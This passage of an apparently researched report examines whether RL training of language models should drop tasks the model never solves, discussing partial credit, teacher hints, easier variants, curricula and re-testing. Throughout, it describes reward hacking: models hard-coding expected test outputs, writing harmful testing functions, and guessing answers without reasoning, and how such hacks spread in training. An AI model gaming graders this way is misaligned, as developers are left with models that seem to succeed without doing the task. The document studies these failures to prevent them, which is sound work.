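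The same study also trained three models on larger sets of MATH problems, sorted by the results of eight attempts at each problem. One set contained the problems the model solved at least once, which are the ones a zero-pass filter would keep. (A second definition in the study also excludes the problems the model solved every time.) Another set contained only the problems the model failed all eight times. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

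| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Solved at least once in 8 attempts | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Never solved in 8 attempts | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

Leaving out the never-solved problems raised the average for all three models, but by one point or less. Differences that small mean little here, because the study gives two averages for the smallest model trained on all problems, 37.6 and 36.7, and solving one more of the AIME benchmark's 30 problems adds 0.67 points to the average. It is safer to conclude that dropping these problems did not measurably lower the average.

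However, the runs were short. The full-data run lasted 58 steps of 128 problems, so each of the 7,500 training problems came up about once. A problem the model failed at the start had almost no chance to become useful later, so the experiment could not have detected any benefit from keeping such problems in a longer run.

### When the first success teaches the wrong thing

Training only on never-solved problems made two of the three models slightly worse. If every attempt had kept failing, the models would hardly have changed, so they must have started to earn reward on some of these problems. To see what a model learns from such rewards, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time, including ten that it had failed eight times.

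The model never earned any reward on three of the ten problems, and training on them changed the benchmark average by less than two points. On the other seven, the model went from low or zero reward to solving the problem almost every time. Five of those seven runs raised the benchmark average and two lowered it. Scores on MATH-500, one of the benchmarks, ranged from 48.0 to 71.4, compared with 64.0 before training. The best result came from a problem on which the model already earned a reward of 0.43 when training began, so its eight failures on that problem in screening were probably bad luck.

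The study traced some of the damage to how the model had earned its reward. On one geometry problem, the model wrote the final answer, 40, without any reasoning, and received full reward because it was correct. Training on that problem cut the average length of its answers on other problems from 511 tokens (short pieces of text) to 46. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before most of the loss in accuracy, so a developer who tracks answer length might notice the problem early.

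A lucky guess earns the reward without doing the task, though it doesn't exploit a flaw in the answer key. Here the habit of guessing spread to other problems, much as a hack might. A zero-pass filter that counts only legitimate solutions would have to treat such a guess as a failure, but a grader that compares only final answers would pass it.

Other harmful problems had wrong answer keys. In one, a man takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of the daily pills cost $1.50 each, and the other five cost $5.50 more each. The total cost is $574, but the key lists 41, the cost of a single day. A model therefore gets full reward if it forgets to multiply by 14 and none if it answers correctly. With this key the honest pass rate will always be zero, so dropping or repairing the problem loses nothing.

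### The cost over a whole run

Zhu and Han tracked unsolved problems over a much longer run. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary GRPO on 2,000 competition-mathematics problems for 1,200 steps. At intervals, they gave the model eight new attempts at each of the 147 problems that it had failed 64 times before training. By step 300 to 400, it solved about 24% of them, or roughly 35 problems. Progress then stopped, and at step 1,200 the model still had not solved more than three-quarters of them.

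An offline filter would therefore have removed about 35 problems that became solvable, or 1.8% of the training set, along with more than 110 that the model still couldn't solve. It would also have avoided the roughly 7% of attempts that the run made on these 147 problems. The filter may have prevented less learning than the 35 problems suggest, because a model can become able to solve a problem without practicing on it. Zhu and Han also tested the model on 22 unsolved problems outside the training set, and its accuracy on these rose from 0.6% to 23.9% through practice on other problems. They didn't measure the filter's effect on learning directly by training a model on the 2,000 problems without the 147.

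Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, studied the moment when a model first earns a reward on a problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 1,024 mathematics problems for ten steps, with eight attempts per problem at each step. They then went back to the step with the most new successes and repeated training from there with different random draws. In one of these replays, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, while 116 went the other way.

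Many of these jumps are probably chance, since movement in both directions was nearly equal. A smaller experiment with programming problems also suggests chance. In 83 of 633 cases (13%) where a model had failed a problem eight times, it solved the problem at least once at the next step. A model with a constant success rate of 1.7% would do so just as often. A change from no successes in eight attempts to one in eight therefore isn't evidence of learning by itself.

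Tests with 64 attempts per problem give clearer evidence. On Math-Beyond, a set of especially hard problems, 134 were unsolved when the replays began. On average, 12 of them became solved in one replay and about 8 in the other, while about 5 solved problems became unsolved in each. Some of these changes are still due to chance, but more problems became solved than unsolved, which suggests learning.

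### Harder training sets

Two programming studies found large improvements on hard problems, though neither isolated the tasks that the model never solved. In *Scaling Data Difficulty*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected a dataset of 13,300 recent and difficult competitive programming problems called MicroCoder. To remove easy problems, they had GPT-4o rate each problem's difficulty three times, and set the cutoff by comparing its ratings with a small model's success in four attempts.

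They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per problem and tested it on newer problems from LiveCodeBench. With the algorithm from *DAPO*, the model solved 40.7% after training on MicroCoder and 36.3% after training on DeepCoder, a widely used collection. The difference was largest on medium problems, where the model solved 41.3% with MicroCoder and 32.2% with DeepCoder. On hard problems, it solved 12.2% and 10.0%, respectively.

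MicroCoder differs from DeepCoder in age and origin as well as difficulty. In a narrower test, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model rose by 1.7 points when only the easy problems were removed from each of two existing collections. This supports training less on easy problems, which is compatible with also removing unsolved ones. The reward in these runs was 0 or 1, so the gains must have come from hard problems that the model solved at least occasionally.

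In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used about 500 steps of GRPO to train two versions of the K2-Think model to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They tested each version on 156 problems before and after training, with ten attempts per problem. The pass rate rose from 64.5% to 71.8% for one version and from 67.1% to 73.1% for the other. Gains were largest on problems that the model had initially solved less than 20% of the time, but at least ten problems remained unsolved throughout.

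The model never trained on these validation problems, so the result shows where it improved but not whether hard or unsolved training tasks caused the improvement. Part of the pattern would also appear without any special benefit for hard problems. A problem the model already solves 95% of the time can improve by only five percentage points, and a problem chosen for its low score in ten attempts will tend to score higher on a second test.

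The unsolved problems in this study also show how hard it is to tell when a task is beyond a model's ability. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, including leading commercial ones, and every model failed every attempt at six problems. They attribute these failures to complex timing or unusual specifications. But one of the six requires only eight D flip-flops, a very simple circuit that stores eight bits. A fault in that task or its test seems more likely than a gap in all 17 models' knowledge.

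### Partial credit followed by full credit

A model trained with GRPO can learn from a task it never solves if some failed attempts get higher rewards than others. For programming tasks, the simplest way to do this is to reward each attempt for the share of tests it passes. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the factories, so the model could not have seen solutions before.

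Sun and colleagues ran their main experiment on a family of puzzles in which the factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colors, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. They trained the model on 742 of the puzzles in three ways, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each.

- With reward only for passing every test, the model learned nothing, because no attempt earned any reward.
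- With reward for the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stopped. Fewer than 0.01% of attempts passed every test.
- With partial credit first and full-pass reward afterward, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. It then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The partial credit helped by bringing the model close enough to produce an occasional full solution. At 768 attempts per step, even a full-pass rate of 0.1% produces a success in most steps, and GRPO reinforces a lone success strongly. Partial credit alone was apparently too weak a reward to move the model from a nearly correct factory to a correct one.

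This is the strongest evidence here that unsolved tasks can be valuable over a whole run. A developer who screened these puzzles with 128 attempts would have dropped all of them, as would one who gave up after 400 steps of full-pass training. But the 742 puzzles are variations on one problem, so a strategy that solves one probably solves the others too. If the unsolved tasks were unrelated, a model would have less chance to benefit from a single discovery.

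Partial credit also creates new ways to earn reward without doing the task. In these puzzles, a factory that accepts every tape would pass every test where the right answer is to accept. In ordinary programming tasks, a model can write the expected outputs of a few known tests directly into its code. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels out the size of the reward when only one attempt earns any. If one of 16 attempts passes a single test and the others pass none, that attempt's advantage is 3.87, the same as if it had passed every test.

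*RefineRL* (2026) addresses this with a reward that counts the tests an attempt passes before its first failure and gives more weight to later tests, to discourage programs that handle only the early ones. Suppose that in a group of 16, one attempt passes the first two of ten tests by hard-coding the answers, another passes the first nine honestly, and the rest pass none. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the hard-coded attempt gets an advantage of +0.60. If the reward is the square of that share, its advantage is −0.07, so training slightly discourages it. But if no other attempt passes any test, the hard-coded attempt's advantage is again 3.87 with either reward. The weighting therefore doesn't discourage hard-coding on the hardest tasks until an honest attempt makes some progress.

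Switching to full-pass reward stops rewarding partial solutions, but it doesn't immediately remove a habit of hard-coding answers learned earlier. As long as every attempt fails at least one test, all rewards are zero and nothing discourages hard-coding. Any hack that passes the whole test suite earns full reward in both phases. In the LeetCode experiments by Wong and colleagues, partial credit reduced the advantage of such hacks but barely delayed them.

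### Hints from a stronger model

A hint makes a task easier to solve without changing the reward. Zhu and Han had DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, write a step-by-step solution to each unsolved problem. They put the first part of the solution in the prompt and asked the smaller model for a complete answer. The table shows how often Qwen3-1.7B succeeded at least once in eight attempts on the 147 problems.

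| Share of the solution in the prompt | Problems solved in 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| One quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

A quarter of a solution was thus enough to make a third of these problems usable for GRPO. But the model must eventually solve problems without hints, so Zhu and Han withdraw them using a method called Monotone Frontier Curriculum, which sets a maximum hint length for each problem. For a solution with eight steps, each visit to the problem at first reveals a random number of steps from zero to eight. If the model is given three steps and at least four of its eight attempts succeed, the maximum falls to three. Later visits then reveal zero to three steps, so one in four gives no hint. The maximum never rises, even if later attempts fail.

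Zhu and Han trained on the 128 shortest problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 could solve. They compared this run with ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems, with the same number of steps and attempts.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average over nine benchmarks | 22 held-out unsolved problems | AIME problems solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 0.6 | 57.8% |
| GRPO on 2,000 problems, no hints | 44.3 | 23.9 | 60.0% |
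| GRPO on 128 unsolved problems, shrinking hints | 47.3 | 31.8 | 70.0% |

The smaller Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar advantage, averaging 34.0 against 31.3 for ordinary GRPO. Training Qwen3-1.7B to imitate the 128 teacher solutions raised its average only to 39.8, so the gain did not come just from copying them. By the end of the run, about 60% of visits included no hint. An earlier method that can lengthen hints again after failures reached about 40% of visits without hints and an average of 45.8.

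These gains show that unsolved problems can be useful for training, but not that they are better than other problems. The run on 2,000 problems had no help from a teacher, so it differed in both the hints and the problems. A run with hints on 128 problems that the model could sometimes solve would have separated the two effects. For a developer who will not add hints, the relevant result is the plain GRPO run, in which most of the 147 problems stayed unsolved.

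Hints should reduce hacking when they lead to more honest successes. In a group of eight, four honest successes would cut a lone hack's advantage from 2.65 to 0.77. Discarding the 11 problems that the teacher failed is also a rough check on the tasks, because it confirms that the grader accepts an answer the teacher can find for each remaining problem.

That check is weaker for software tasks. A teacher can pass a test suite with a hack, in which case the flawed task would stay in training and the smaller model would see how to cheat. A correct solution may also help a model find loopholes. In Rajan's audit, a model told to cheat found hacks for many more tasks when it could see the correct fix. Zhu and Han used only mathematics problems and checked the final answers with a rule-based checker, so their experiment doesn't test these risks.

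### Easier versions of the same task

A developer can also add easier tasks that require the same skill, instead of adding hints to the original task. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested this on a problem of finding paths through a graph. The model never found a correct path, even with methods that offered denser rewards or encouraged more varied attempts. When the training set also included easier graphs, the model eventually solved the original ones with the same training algorithm.

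Denser rewards failed there, but in the Manufactoria experiment partial credit made learning possible. This is probably because partial credit helps only if better partial answers lead toward a full solution. Easier tasks don't depend on this, but the developer has to be able to make them, which is easy for graphs and hard for software repairs taken from real projects.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* made easier problems from existing ones by hiding one number in the question, supplying the original answer, and asking the model for the hidden number. For instance, a question about the cost of three dozen eggs at 50 cents each becomes a question about how many dozen eggs at 50 cents each cost $18. The method uses two wordings, so a problem with *m* numbers yields up to 2*m* new questions.

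The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.9 on the five benchmarks after training on rewritten versions of the problems it had failed eight times. It averaged 31.9 after training on the original versions and 36.7 after training on the full MATH set. Training on the rewritten problems therefore worked about as well as training on the full set, although the rewritten problems were different questions from the ones the model had failed.

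Rewriting also has risks. It relies on the original answer key, so the question about the pills would produce new questions with false premises. The hidden number is often a small whole number, which a model can guess more easily than the answer to a competition problem, and a model that guesses correctly without reasoning would learn the same habit as in the geometry example. With software tasks, easier versions that use the same test system share its loopholes. They produce more honest successes that are rewarded alongside hacks, but only on the easier versions. If the original task remains unsolved, hacks are still the only attempts rewarded on it.

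### Learning from groups that all fail

The remaining methods keep the original task and change what happens when every attempt fails. Zhu and colleagues found that failed attempts differ in a potentially useful way. At each point in an answer, the model is more or less uncertain about what to write next. They measured this uncertainty as entropy, *H*, and calculated

$$d=\frac{\text{mean of } e^{H} \text{ over the first 20\% of the attempt}}{\text{mean of } e^{H} \text{ over the whole attempt}}$$

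The quantity *e*<sup>H</sup> is roughly the number of continuations to which the model gives substantial probability. A high *d* means that this number was larger near the beginning than later. Failed attempts tended to have a higher *d* when the model later solved the problem than when it did not.

The paper's method, NAPO, uses this difference whenever a whole group fails. It rescales *d* to run from 0 to 1 within the group and uses the negative as the advantage, so the attempt with the most early uncertainty gets −1 and the one with the least gets 0. NAPO penalizes the more promising failures most, on the reasoning that a penalty has more effect where the model was close to choosing something else and barely changes a confident mistake. If any attempt in the group succeeds, NAPO uses the normal GRPO advantages.

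Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with NAPO and, separately, with GRPO, then gave each version 256 attempts per problem. The NAPO version solved 80.0% of the problems on AIME 2024, and the GRPO version solved 70.0%. On AIME 2025, the figures were 53.3% and 46.7%. Each test has only 30 problems, so NAPO's gains were three problems and two. With a single attempt, NAPO was slightly better on AIME 2024 and slightly worse on AIME 2025. With Llama-3.1-8B and 256 attempts, NAPO did better than GRPO on three tests but worse on AIME 2025, where it solved 13.3% of the problems and GRPO solved 20.0%.

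The choice of penalty matters a great deal. When every failed attempt in an all-fail group received the same small penalty of −0.1, the model solved roughly 26% of AIME 2024 problems within eight attempts. That was about 27 percentage points lower than with NAPO, and also lower than GRPO (49%) and the untrained model (34%). Giving every failure the same penalty can evidently do more harm than ignoring the group, so dropping the group is a reasonable default.

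RL-ZVP, which Le, Jeon and colleagues introduced in *No Prompt Left Behind*, also uses the model's uncertainty, but sets a separate advantage for each token in an attempt. It scored up to 8.61 points higher than GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. The method learns from groups of attempts that all succeed as well as groups that all fail, so this figure doesn't isolate the benefit of learning from unsolved tasks.

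NAPO only penalizes failed attempts, so it cannot reinforce a hack before the hack succeeds. It may also discourage some failed tricks that GRPO would ignore. But it penalizes honest failures too, and it is designed to make the first rewarded attempt come sooner. On an unsolvable task, that attempt can only be a hack, and once it occurs, NAPO returns to the GRPO formula and reinforces it strongly. A developer would therefore need to remove unsolvable tasks before using such a method. Zhu and colleagues did not count hacks, and their programming experiment tested only whether early uncertainty predicts a later success. Uncertainty was a weak predictor: roughly 61% of the time, it ranked a problem that was about to be solved above one that was not, compared with 50% for guessing.

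A third approach, in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, gives failed attempts a substitute reward. The researchers used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features and identified those most active during reasoning. When all attempts at a problem earn the same reward, attempts that activate these features more strongly get a higher substitute reward. This method and a related change to how updates weight each token raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 36.7 to 38.4. About 1.3 points of the gain came from solving two more AIME problems.

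This substitute reward is riskier than a penalty because a model can earn it without a correct answer. Training could favor text that activates the reasoning features whether or not the reasoning is sound, so the model could learn to exploit this reward as well as the ordinary one. On an unsolvable task, that pressure would continue as long as the task stayed in the training set, because no honest answer would bring the ordinary reward back into use.

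## Curricula and the stock of near-impossible tasks

A zero-pass filter keeps or drops each task once, while a curriculum controls which tasks the model trains on at each point in training. Most curricula favor tasks that the model solves about half the time, so they already include little training on tasks it never solves. Whether a developer also needs a filter depends partly on how many near-impossible tasks remain as the model improves.

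### Why curricula aim for the middle

If a share *p* of attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is *p*. A passing attempt is 1 − *p* above the average and a failing one is *p* below it, so the variance of the reward is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

The variance of a task's pass-or-fail results is highest, at 0.25, when half the attempts pass, and zero when all pass or all fail. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) uses this variance to measure a task's learnability. Intuitively, a model learns from the contrast between passes and failures in a group of attempts, and *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) counts the pairs of one pass and one failure. Eight attempts with four passes contain 16 such pairs, while eight attempts with one pass contain seven. The target pass rate of one half applies to tasks during training, not to the finished model.

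GRPO flattens this curve because it divides by the standard deviation, which gives every mixed group (one with both passes and failures) the same total squared advantage. In *ThinkPrior* (2026), the expected signal from a task therefore depends only on the chance that its group is mixed. In the growth equation of Rad and colleagues, learning slows sharply as the pass rate nears 0% or 100%. The table gives each measure as a share of its value at a pass rate of 50%.

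| Pass rate | Reward variance | Chance of a mixed group of eight | Speed of learning in the growth equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 75% | 91% | 65% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 0.3% |

All three measures are highest for tasks of middling difficulty, but they differ widely on how much a hard task is worth. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested this with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 24 random seeds. A filter that chose problems with predicted pass rates near 50% improved on ordinary GRPO. A filter aimed at 25%, which still avoided problems near zero, did no better than no filter. The table would suggest a better result for tasks at 25%. This counts against the idea that harder tasks are always better, though the experiment didn't test unsolved tasks.

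The formula also treats pass rates of 10% and 90% as equally useful. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) argues that the harder task is more useful, because its pass rate is usually rising toward the intermediate range, while a nearly solved task has already passed through it. Its method makes a few pilot attempts at each task, then uses the remaining attempts on tasks whose pilot pass rate falls within a range that extends further toward hard tasks than toward easy ones.

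These curricula all rely on measured pass rates. If a task's only successes are hacks, its measured pass rate *p* rises as the hack spreads, and *p*(1 − *p*) peaks when half the attempts are hacks. Such a curriculum would give the task little training time before the first hack and the most while the hack was spreading.

### Matching difficulty to competence

Kong and colleagues developed a curriculum called Competence-Difficulty Alignment Sampling (CDAS). It estimates a difficulty *D* for each task and a competence *C* for the model, then picks tasks where *D* is close to *C*. Because a single pass rate is noisy, the estimates use every earlier visit to a task.

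1. All difficulties and the competence start at 0. During the first pass through the data, the system picks tasks at random.
2. For each task in a batch, it calculates an expected pass rate, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*C* − *D*)</sup>). This is 0.5 when competence equals difficulty.
3. After the attempts, it subtracts the actual pass rate from the expected one. A positive result means that the task was harder than expected.
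4. The task's new difficulty is the average of these differences over all visits so far.
5. The new competence is the average difficulty of all tasks with the sign reversed, so it rises when tasks turn out to be easy.
6. Half of the next batch consists of tasks harder than the competence and half of easier ones, starting with the closest in each case.

For example, a task that the model fails in all eight attempts on the first visit gets a difficulty of 0.5, and one that it solves in six of eight gets −0.25.

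Kong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 MATH problems and compared CDAS with four other ways of choosing them. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks after 110 steps.

| How the run chose problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 44.09 |
| Switching to the hardest labeled levels halfway | 44.44 |
| Favoring problems with low pass rates | 44.66 |
| Dynamic sampling, as in *DAPO* | 45.52 |
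| CDAS | 45.89 |

CDAS's lead over dynamic sampling is too small to mean much. On programming problems, CDAS scored 18.2% and dynamic sampling 18.3%, compared with 15.2% for random choice. CDAS has a clearer advantage in speed, because it avoids the discarded attempts that make dynamic sampling slow.

CDAS doesn't remove any task. Once the model stops changing, the estimates settle, and the formulas then separate harder from easier tasks at a pass rate of 0.5 − *C*, where *C* is the model's competence. This threshold is 50% at a competence of 0 and 20% at 0.3. Half of each batch comes from below the threshold, so as the model improves, it gets tasks it solves less and less often. In the MATH run, the share of problems that gave no signal fell quickly at first and rose slightly toward the end. Kong and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the harder half of the batch, which by then included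 more problems with a pass rate of zero.

### How the stock changes as a model improves

One argument for a permanent filter is that some tasks will be nearly impossible for a model however capable it becomes. A simple calculation shows when this holds. Suppose that a model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Suppose a model's pass rate on a task is 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty and below 2% when the difficulty exceeds its ability by more than 3.9. Suppose also that task difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 20.

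| Difficulties in the pool | Ability | Passed under 2% of the time | Passed 2–98% of the time | Passed over 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 4 | 61% | 39% | under 1% |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 31% | 39% | 31% |
| 0 to 20 | 16 | under 1% | 39% | 61% |
| 6 to 26 | 10 | 61% | 39% | under 1% |

In a fixed pool, the share of near-impossible tasks halves as ability rises from 4 to 10 and almost disappears by 16. In the last row, the developer has replaced the tasks below difficulty 6, which the model now nearly always solves, with tasks between 20 and 26, bringing the near-impossible share back to 61%. The argument therefore holds for pools that developers keep replenishing with much harder tasks, but weakens for fixed pools.

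The share of near-impossible tasks also depends on how developers replenish the pool. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and multiplication problems whose difficulty a program can set. When the range of difficulty was fixed and very easy, the model eventually mastered every problem and had nothing left to learn from. When the fixed range extended to very hard problems, only a small fraction were useful at any time. The best results came from raising the maximum difficulty by one level whenever the model solved at least 90% of problems at the current maximum, and retiring the easiest levels. In the calculation above, a pool that followed the model this closely might run from difficulty 6 to 14 when the model's ability is 10, and only about 1% of its tasks would be near-impossible. But developers can't adjust the difficulty of tasks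 collected from real software projects this finely.

Task difficulty may not be evenly spread in real pools either. *SWE-Master* (2026) made three to 12 attempts at each of its software tasks and found that the model solved most of them either every time or never. Making so few attempts exaggerates this pattern, since a model with a 17% chance of solving a task will fail three times in a row 57% of the time. But if there really are few tasks of intermediate difficulty, a model could improve for a while without many unsolved tasks becoming solvable.

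The formula also leaves out unsolvable tasks, which stay at zero whatever the model's ability. If 5% of the tasks in the fixed pool are unsolvable, they make up 8% of the near-impossible tasks at ability 4, 15% at ability 10 and 91% at ability 16. So as a model improves on a fixed pool, the tasks it still never solves are increasingly likely to be defective, which strengthens the argument for removing or repairing them.

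### Task order and the onset of hacking

A curriculum can change when hacking takes over without removing any tasks from the pool. The evidence comes from *SimHack*, which collected 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs include more than 19 million attempts and cover 33 recipes, which are combinations of model, task order, learning rate and other settings.

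In the 305 runs where the model could write its own testing function, an attempt counted as a hack if it included a harmful one, even if the code also solved the problem. In the 20 runs where passing the prompt's examples was enough, an attempt counted as a hack only if it passed every example and failed every other test. Hacking onset was the first step at which at least half the attempts were hacks.

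Running every possible recipe would be expensive, so *SimHack* replaces the language model with a table of probabilities. Each task has a probability of a correct answer, a hack and any other outcome, estimated from 256 or 1,024 attempts before training. At each simulated step, the program takes the tasks that the recipe schedules, draws outcomes at random and scores them against their group as GRPO would. It then updates the probabilities for every task, including those not in the batch. In simplified form, the update is

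$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=\Delta+\eta\,(A\,\Delta+b)$$

where Δ is how far training has moved the log-odds of a behavior on a task, and η is the learning rate. The term *A* strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and *b* adds new ones, including those that spread from other tasks. Both depend on the outcomes in the batch, and the program learns how from a few real runs.

Using ten real runs of the smaller model, the simulator forecast the median onset of hacking in the larger model for eight recipes, with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe had an average error of 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the forecast and real order. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never took over. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. A high initial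 hack rate did not reliably lead to an early onset, so that rate alone would not have been enough to predict onset.

The researchers then used the simulator to choose four task orders designed to delay hacking, and tested them in real training. They compared these with a random order and with orders that put easy tasks first, hack-prone tasks first or hack-prone tasks last. On average, hacking onset came 96.6% later under the selected orders, so mostly honest training lasted nearly twice as many steps. The share of correct answers without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms (for example, 41.9% instead of 40%). The researchers measured this share before onset, so some of the gain may reflect the extra steps.

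Easy-first training reached hacking onset earlier than many alternatives. *SimHack* suggests this may be because hard tasks become concentrated late in training, where fewer correct answers compete with hacks. The runs did not test this conjecture. One test would be to repeat the easy-first order without the tasks that had no honest success in the initial 1,024 attempts. If the conjecture is right, hacking should start later. The simulator is less suited to this question because it replaces every zero probability with a small positive number, so its forecasts for never-solved tasks depend partly on that number.

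If easy-first training does speed up hacking in general, the finding matters for large models too, since some are trained this way. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes a curriculum that moves gradually from tasks with high pass rates to tasks with low ones. The curriculum gave more stable learning across subjects than random order, but the comparison did not measure hacking.

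Hacking also began at an earlier step when the model made more attempts per task. *SimHack* attributes this to the greater chance of discovering a rare hack, as the theory predicts. But a step with 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks contains four times as many attempts as a step with 16 at each, so hacking may not have begun after fewer total attempts.

The simulator can also rank tasks by how strongly hacking spreads from them, and this ranking did not simply follow the number of hacks per task. The top-ranked task was to count the ways to color a grid, and one hack returned the right number for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which tasks to repair or remove, including some that the model can solve honestly.

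### How a one-time filter goes out of date

A filter applied before training uses the starting model's pass rates, which go out of date as the model learns. In the fixed pool from the earlier calculation, a filter at ability 4 drops every task above difficulty 7.9. Once the model reaches ability 10, it would solve half of the dropped tasks on at least 2% of attempts, so those tasks could be useful. It would also solve 77% of the kept tasks on more than 98% of attempts, so those would teach it little.

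For *Magistral* (2025), Mistral had an existing model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times and removed the problems that the model never solved or solved too often. It trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest, then used that stronger model to screen the entire original collection again. Mistral considers the second screening crucial because the weaker model alone would have misjudged valuable hard problems. In *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), by contrast, most of the problems that looked suitable from past pass rates but failed a fresh check had become too easy.

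*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes filtering the remaining data again with newer versions of the model during training. This catches tasks that have become too easy, but it can't bring back tasks that the first filter deleted.

Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, measured how often questions that give no training signal later start to give one. They trained models to answer questions by searching the web, with a pool of 10,000 questions and four attempts per visit. A question with mixed results left the pool after the model had trained on it, while one that the model failed or solved on all four attempts gave no signal and stayed. About 20% of the questions that the 1.7-billion-parameter model saw went from giving no signal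 to giving one. By the end of training, these questions supplied three-quarters of the groups of attempts that affected the model.

About 40% of these recovered questions had previously looked too easy, which means the model had begun to fail some of them. Chance explains part of the movement in both directions, because four attempts are a weak test. With eight attempts per question, fewer questions changed status. With the same total number of attempts, recycling still raised the average score from 64.1 to 66.0 for the smaller model and from 69.7 to 71.3 for a 4-billion-parameter model.

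Recycling would have a mixed effect on hacking, which Coelho and colleagues did not measure. An unsolvable task with a loophole would stay available until the model hacked it, so the model would have many chances to find the hack. But the task would then leave the pool, so training would reinforce the hack on that task only once unless the developer refilled the pool.

A filter against hacking can also become outdated in a way that pass rates don't show. If a hack replaces honest solutions on a task the filter kept, the measured pass rate may rise while the honest pass rate falls to zero. Developers therefore need to re-test the tasks they keep as well as those they drop.

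### Re-testing dropped tasks

The simplest way to re-test a task is to put it back into training. After each epoch, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removes problems with a pass rate of 0% or 100%, then returns each hard one with 10% probability and each easy one with 1% probability. The paper's rationale is that the model may have learned to solve the hard problems and may have forgotten how to solve the easy ones. About 90% of the training samples then contribute to learning.

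If this rule applies to groups of eight attempts, a task that the model never solves would be in training about 9% of the time in the long run. But a task with a steady success rate of 17% would be there only about 31% of the time, because the model fails all eight attempts in 23% of visits and the task then stays out until it is readmitted. Without readmission, the filter would have a 72% chance of removing that task within five passes. Chakma and colleagues warn about a similar effect when researchers combine pass-or-fail labels from several runs, and recommend pooling the attempts into one larger sample instead.

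Returning a task directly to training is risky if it has a loophole, because the first attempt to earn reward also changes the model. It is safer to re-test the task with the current model and leave those attempts out of training. A hack found this way does not change the model, and the developer can repair the flaw it exposes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* comes close to this method, because its developers measured pass rates again with their best model once progress had stalled and then built a new curriculum.

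Testing 1,000 dropped tasks 64 times each takes 64,000 attempts, about as many as eight training steps in *DAPO*. For long software tasks like those used to train Reflection AI's Beam model, with a median of 12 minutes per attempt, the same number of attempts would take about 12,800 hours of running time, spread over many machines. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested each problem more heavily. Before each of three rounds of training, they gave the model up to 256 attempts at every problem and did this three times with different random draws.

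Results from Cai and colleagues also suggest that re-testing after ordinary training may recover few tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of benchmark problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. When they added a few worked solutions from a teacher and reselected the difficulty range each round, the share was 9.8 points higher than before training. In Zhu and Han's experiments, however, ordinary training made about a quarter of the unsolved training problems solvable, so the share recovered probably depends on the tasks and the model.

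A re-test also needs a grader the model can't game, because the training grader would readmit tasks the model has learned to hack.

Finally, the developer needs a rule for how many honest successes are enough. The table shows how two possible rules would work with 64 attempts.

| Honest pass rate | Readmitted after at least one success | Readmitted after at least three successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27% | 0.4% |
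| 2% | 73% | 14% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 96% |

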